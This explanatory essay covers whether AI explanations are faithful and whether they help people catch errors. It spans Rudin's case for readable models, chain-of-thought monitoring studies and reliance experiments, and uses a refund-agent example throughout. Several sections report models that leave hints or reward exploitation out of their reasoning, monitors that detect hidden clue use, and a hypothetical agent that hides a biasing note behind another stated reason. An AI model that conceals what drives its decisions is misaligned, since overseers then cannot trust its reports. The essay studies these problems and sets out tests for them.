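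An explanation such as "€250 more income" assumes that everything else stays the same. If the applicant earns the extra €250 by changing jobs, he may lose points for having a new employer. The explanation also does little to help an officer judge whether the refusal was sound. If the program counted the same missed payment twice, she will still see "€250 more income".

Past cases show the officer how similar people fared, which may help her judge the risk. But unless the program decides by comparing cases, a separate search has picked them, and they may not have affected the score.

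### Attributions that misled

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and it can easily be one without the other. Faithfulness is difficult to test because nobody has a correct account of the model's reasoning to compare the explanation with, so researchers mostly test predictions that follow from the explanation. For example, if income is given as the decisive input, a large change in income should change the result.

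Rudin (2018) shows in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation can look convincing but contain almost no information. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that a model relies on. For a photograph of a Siberian husky, the map of the evidence for "husky" highlighted the dog, but the map for "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. Someone who saw only the first map would probably conclude that the model had learned what a husky looks like. Rudin criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct label.

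Rudin's other example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple linear model to approximate its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS doesn't. An accurate imitation of a model may therefore use different inputs from the model itself. COMPAS could still be unfair, since a program can disadvantage a group through age and criminal history alone.

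*IDP-PGFE* notes that people can deliberately construct misleading SHAP explanations that hide a model's biases. A bank that supplies both the model and the explanation tool has an interest in what the explanations show, so an auditor should be able to query the model directly.

A language model asked how much each part of its input mattered can also give an explanation that doesn't match what it did. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested models' explanations of their own answers, including which words mattered and what change would reverse the answer. Such claims can be tested by making the change and asking the model again. Faithfulness varied so much with the model and the task that the paper concludes people can't generally trust these explanations.

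### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin mainly argues that nobody should have to rely on a separate explanation for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and the bank could use it directly. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and the officer can't tell which one. A readable model, such as a short list of rules or a points table, is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches what the model does.

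Rudin again uses COMPAS as her example. It uses more than 130 factors, while a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. If typing errors affect 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. A judge can also see from the three rules that they ignore the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. She thinks courts keep buying complicated models partly because no company can make much money from three rules.

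The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee write that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often hard for even experts to interpret, so they developed SHAP to explain such models' predictions. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data (tables with meaningful columns such as income). When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

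The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of data. A loan application is a table, so a bank could build a readable model and measure how much accuracy, if any, it loses compared with a complicated one. Only a substantial loss would justify the complicated model. For photographs and free text, Rudin accepts that complex models have large advantages, though she thinks designers can make parts of them interpretable. The refund agent needs a complex model to read customers' emails, but it could still use her idea for part of its work. A language model would extract the delivery date and any reported fault, and a short written rule would decide the refund. An employee could then check the whole rule, and would have to check only the extracted facts against the email and photograph.

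### Four versions of a model's reasoning

Most current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like the ideal explanation because it is in plain language and often covers the whole process of reaching the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using such reasoning also treat it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

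The text an operator sees may be several steps removed from the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish the computation, the raw reasoning text, the summary that a provider may release in place of that text, and the explanation written for the user. Each step can lose or distort information. For example, a summary may omit a sentence expressing doubt about the delivery date and so sound more confident than the original.

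Even the raw text can misrepresent the computation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways this happens and a test for each.

| What can go wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions the hint |
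| The model needs to write something to reach its answer, but the words don't reflect the computation | Alter or delete parts of the text, and check whether the answers get worse as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden content | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and check whether the answers get worse |

No single test covers all three, so a model that passes the hint test may still fail another.

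### Do models mention the hints they use?

In the best-known hint test, run in 2025, Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. Unfaithful explanations were also longer than faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking explanation is no sign that the model has included everything.

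Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and got much more varied results. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an operator who saw only the final answers would have missed most of them. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

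Exam questions with a hint in the user's message also differ from the work of an agent, which gets much of its information through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether their reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The same clue arrived either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

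If refund agents behave the same way, an agent that finds an internal note calling a customer "difficult" could refuse her refund partly because of the note and mention only the thirty-day limit. Gema and colleagues tested slanted answers to opinion questions, not decisions about money, so the size of the effect may differ. But the employee has good reason to look at what the tools returned as well as the agent's reasoning.

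### The case for incomplete explanations

An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

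The gain is how much an explanation reduces an observer's errors in predicting a model's decisions. If the observer predicts 70% correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. In a test with AI models as observers and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, explanations from 18 models produced gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

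Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, giving the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* makes the strongest case for reading the reasoning text, which it treats as a scratchpad that a model needs for complicated work. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, but planning sabotage probably takes several steps, which should appear on the scratchpad.

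In 2025, METR tested this with maths problems that the models could not solve without a clue. Some clues gave the answer outright, while others took work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. In 21,272 runs where the models couldn't have used the clue without written reasoning, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. An AI detector given the reasoning but not the clue recognised 99.3% of the runs that used one. It did almost as well on the easy clues, which the models often didn't mention.

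The detector also flagged 3.8% of the honest runs, so if dishonest runs were rare, most of its alarms would be false. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, though attempts to make the models hide their reasoning had little effect on the results.

Even a faithful explanation doesn't help if the reader can't judge it. Li and colleagues gave three AI judges computer code, a model's reasoning about the code's security flaws, the model's answer and the reference answer. Across three models, the judges labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, all three judges accepted an analysis that was wrong about how the code measures the length of a text.

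### GPT-6 Astra writes less

METR's argument depends on models needing to write out their reasoning to do complicated things, and that need is shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models without written reasoning, and that monitors are substantially worse at inferring Astra's behaviour from its reasoning than they were with GPT-5.6 Sol.

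Most of the decrease comes from shorter texts, some of them empty or nearly so, that omit the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra writes more, much but not all of the difference disappears. In one test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that opinion. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. An overseer may therefore find an influence mentioned in the answer but not in the reasoning, which is the opposite of the pattern in Young's models.

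Reasoning text is still worth reading, because in the same tests monitors given it did substantially better than those given only the model's actions. It seems most useful for finding problems. If the refund agent writes that it is ignoring the returns policy, somebody should investigate at once, but reasoning that looks impeccable is only weak evidence that nothing else influenced the agent.

Outsiders can't easily follow the trend. Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by October 2026 and found that none reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some results but use different measures, while Google DeepMind's safety reports don't cover faithfulness systematically. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the models' raw reasoning and relevant details of how the models are built.

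A shop can run a simple hint test on its own agent, without waiting for the developers, by giving it the same case with and without the note about the difficult customer. It needs to run each version many times, because the agent's answers can vary between runs and, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so can its explanations. Suppose the agent refuses the refund in 60 of 100 runs with the note and 35 of 100 without it. The note then accounts for roughly 25 refusals. If the note appears in the agent's reasoning for only five refusals, the agent is leaving out something that affects its decisions, and the shop should probably stop showing it such notes.

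## Do explanations help people catch errors?

Even an accurate explanation of what the model did helps an operator only if it improves her decisions. Designers hope that she will read why a program recommends refusing a loan and accept the advice only if the reasons are good. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments. In many of them, explanations either changed little or made people accept the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

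### Appropriate reliance

People rely appropriately on an AI system when they accept its right advice and reject its wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Experiments have to measure the two separately, because overall accuracy can rise while people get worse at catching errors. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, so she makes 70 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 75 of the right ones and rejects 5 of the wrong ones, so she makes 80 correct decisions but catches half as many errors.

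| What she sees | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| Plus an explanation that persuades her | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
| Plus an explanation that helps her judge | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 88 |

She gets more right with the persuasive explanation only because she agrees with the program more often and it is usually right. She misses 18 errors instead of 10, and would have done even better, with 80 correct, by accepting everything.

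A finer method records her own decision before she sees the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two measures that use it:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where she started out wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where she started out right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her answer.

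An explanation can help people accept correct AI advice but also make them more likely to give up their own correct answers. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar past examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw the weight of each input. But they also abandoned their own correct answers more often than people who saw no explanation.

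*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that judging reliance by outcomes partly rewards luck. If an AI recommends that a loan officer lend to two borrowers with identical applications, and she does, one may default and the other repay. Her reliance then counts as inappropriate in the first case and appropriate in the second, though she couldn't have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she defers when the AI is more likely than she is to be right. This is fairer to her, but it requires a good estimate of her accuracy and the AI's. Most experiments use tasks with a known answer, which reduces the problem.

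### Four earlier experiments

Rudin argues for readable models on the assumption that people who can see how a model works will notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw how much the model added to the price for each bathroom, square foot and so on.

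The hardest case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom and didn't account for the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than people who could not. Yet those who saw a simple version of the model were the best at predicting its output. Mayne and colleagues judge explanations by whether they help people predict a model, but being able to predict a model evidently doesn't guarantee that people will catch its errors.

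Too much information seems to have been the cause. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights on the words behind its answer reached 88%.

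Explanations did not significantly improve results in any of the three tasks, even when a human expert had written them. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear for book reviews, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to see and people learned to be wary.

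Professionals did not do much better in a medical experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models that gave them advice. Half of the clinicians also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

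| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary AI | 75.9% |
| Ordinary AI with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanation | 63.9% |

The biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and the explanations recovered about two of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true benefit could be as large as seven points, but even that would have left the clinicians less accurate than with no AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanation images clearly showed that the models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

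Making people think before they see the AI's advice may help them catch errors. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the plain designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the think-first designs, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click to request the suggestion. The table shows results for the questions the AI got wrong.

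| Design | Followed the wrong advice | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Plain | 64% | 8% |
| Think first | 48% | 27% |

The think-first designs helped, but on these questions people still did much better with no AI. Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same with the plain designs (56%) and the think-first designs (57%), because people who think first also reject more correct advice. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that follows its users' preferences would probably drop those designs.

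### Explanations written by language models

Most of these experiments used highlights or numbers to explain the AI's advice. A language model can instead write a fluent argument, which is easier to read but may be more persuasive.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without a written explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference well within chance. Appropriate reliance still rose by two to four percentage points overall, because people accepted more of the right advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations led people to rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and that their accuracy didn't change.

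Explanations that argue both sides seem to help people catch more errors than one-sided ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations that argued only for the AI's answer with ones that argued for and against it. When the answer was wrong, the odds that people accepted it were 1.7 times higher with the one-sided version. For example, if 40% of people accepted a wrong answer after reading both sides, about 53% would accept it after reading only the argument for it. The two-sided version also led to more correct judgements than showing the answer alone. But users rated the one-sided version most helpful, so ratings are a poor guide here too. An exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that people who read arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong.

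*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that how well AI support works depends on the task, and suggests that different decisions may need different kinds of support.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent success with professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with advice from GPT-4, now an old model. The advice came in three formats.

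| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong advice followed | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first | 63–80% | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a model's wrong advice about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis. This gives little support to the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. When a correct diagnosis came with wrong reasoning, radiologists still followed it 94% of the time, so many of them were probably not checking the reasoning closely.

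Part of the gain came from GPT-4's own diagnoses, which were more accurate when it was asked to reason step by step (16 right out of 20 instead of 15). The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. The long list of diagnoses clearly did harm when its first entry was wrong, perhaps because radiologists stopped looking for diagnoses outside it.

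The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for images. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The 0.8-point gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. In both medical studies, most of the improvement may have come from the advice itself.

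### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

The best account of these mixed results is that explanations help when they make checking an answer much easier than working it out again. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it.

An explanation can save some effort and still have no effect on how many errors people catch. Suppose 2% of the refund agent's recommendations are wrong and each missed error costs the shop €50. A check that catches every error is then worth €1 per case. If the employee's time costs €0.40 a minute and she needs five minutes to redo the whole case, checking costs €2, and the shop is better off if she accepts the recommendation without checking it. An explanation that cuts the time to four minutes doesn't change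 this, because checking still costs €1.60. If the screen shows the customer's photograph beside the rule on faulty goods, and she can check the case in one minute, checking costs €0.40 and is worth doing.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. They asked 731 people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line drawn from the start to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the line ran through a wall.

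- In large mazes, which are slow to solve by hand, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion. In small and medium mazes, there was no clear difference.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, because people had to trace them through the maze themselves.
- When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people in that group accepted no wrong exits at all.
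- People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The mazes were an unusually favourable test because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A language model that refuses a refund for a bad reason can write an explanation that has no obvious error.

Fok and Weld make a similar argument from other people's experiments. They list 29 results and ask whether each explanation let people verify the answer. In the five cases where it did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanations never clearly produced such a gain. But the results were already known when Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern may be weaker than it looks.

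Fok and Weld's examples show that the format of an explanation matters less than the task. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check the AI's answer. If the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may call the film terrible at the end. Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer than whether it helps a person verify that answer. For example, a proof is useful even if the AI found the answer some other way.

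### How well the account fits

The account fits most of the experiments. The amount a model adds per bathroom shows how it reached a price, but a buyer still has to work out whether the price is right. A radiologist who reads GPT-4's reasoning still has to examine the scan. Two-sided arguments, by contrast, save the reader the work of finding the objection. Checking a model's raw reasoning can even take more work than doing the task. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning texts repetitive and hard to follow, and some searched the web to check individual steps.

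Other results fit less well. A clinician should need only a few seconds to notice that a pneumonia model relies on bone density. Fok and Weld would probably answer that such an explanation can discredit the advice but doesn't supply a diagnosis, so the clinician still has to start again. She may also think that the model is right for the wrong reason. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and people could have compared the list with the photograph at a glance. Most didn't, so people also need a reason to look.

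To test properly whether explanations help when they are easy to check, researchers would have to measure how easy each one is to check before they know whether it helped. Otherwise, they could assume afterwards that any explanation that worked must have been easy to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a more direct measure, which is how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

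A shop could test whether explanations help its own staff by planting errors in the refund agent's recommendations and comparing two versions of the screen, one with only the photograph and delivery date and one that adds a paragraph of reasoning. It should count the errors employees catch, the right recommendations they overturn and the minutes they spend. If employees catch no more errors with the reasoning, the shop should remove it.

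### Who reads explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. They found that the engineers who built the models used explanations the most, for debugging and for checks before release. Loan officers, content moderators and other specialists came next, and the people affected by decisions rarely saw any explanation.

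The organisations had practical reasons for this. Explanations often conflicted with what specialists knew about the subject, some took too long to compute while a customer waited, and others risked exposing private data. In some organisations, explanations had become a formality, produced because managers wanted them. Many of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group that promotes good practice, so ordinary companies may have used explanations even less.

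These interviews predate chatbots that show their reasoning to everyone, and there is little newer evidence from workplaces. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), based on interviews with engineers at news organisations, cites research that engineers still use explanation tools mainly for debugging and development. It also cites a finding that data scientists often trust these tools too much and misuse them, so a convincing explanation can mislead even a system's builders.

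AI companies have published little about how often users open the panels that show a model's reasoning. The closest evidence comes from studies of how people use the sources behind an answer. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people using a chat assistant opened the full text of a source less than once per round of the task, whatever the layout. Hiding the sources in a collapsible panel seemed to further discourage people from forming a habit of checking. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer to its evidence. Users became more critical of the answers but found the interface harder to use than an ordinary chat.

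The kind of information people check may matter as much as whether they check any. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more often and the underlying evidence less often. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI may look for evidence first. Still, it is another reason to show the employee the photograph of the coat as well as the agent's account of it.

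### Debugging, contesting and justifying

Explanations can be useful even though they have a poor record of helping people catch single errors. The X-ray images that failed to help clinicians would have been valuable to the developer of a biased model. An engineer who sees the same bones highlighted in hundreds of images has good evidence that the model has learned the wrong thing, even if she doesn't know whether any particular patient has pneumonia. She can then fix the model before any patient is affected.

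Financial companies told Bhatt and colleagues that they wanted explanations for the internal audits that regulation requires. An auditor can change an input slightly and see how much the result moves. If €10 more monthly income turns a clear refusal into a clear approval, the model is probably unstable, whatever the right decision was for that applicant.

People who want to contest a decision can check the facts behind it quickly because they know their own circumstances. An applicant can see immediately that a debt record belongs to another person with the same name, while a loan officer may need an hour to establish this. This is a good argument for telling applicants which facts a program used. It is a weaker argument for telling them how the program weighed those facts, since an applicant can't easily tell whether two missed payments should count for 20 points.

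Companies also use explanations to justify decisions. One told Bhatt and colleagues that it had to "show your work" to customers for underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to answer complaints. People deserve reasons for a refusal even if the reasons don't change it. But if fluent one-sided arguments lead people to accept wrong answers, they could also persuade an applicant with a good case not to appeal. A bank could test this by sending some refused applicants only the reasons for refusal and others the reasons plus the strongest points in their favour, then comparing how many in each group appeal and how many succeed.
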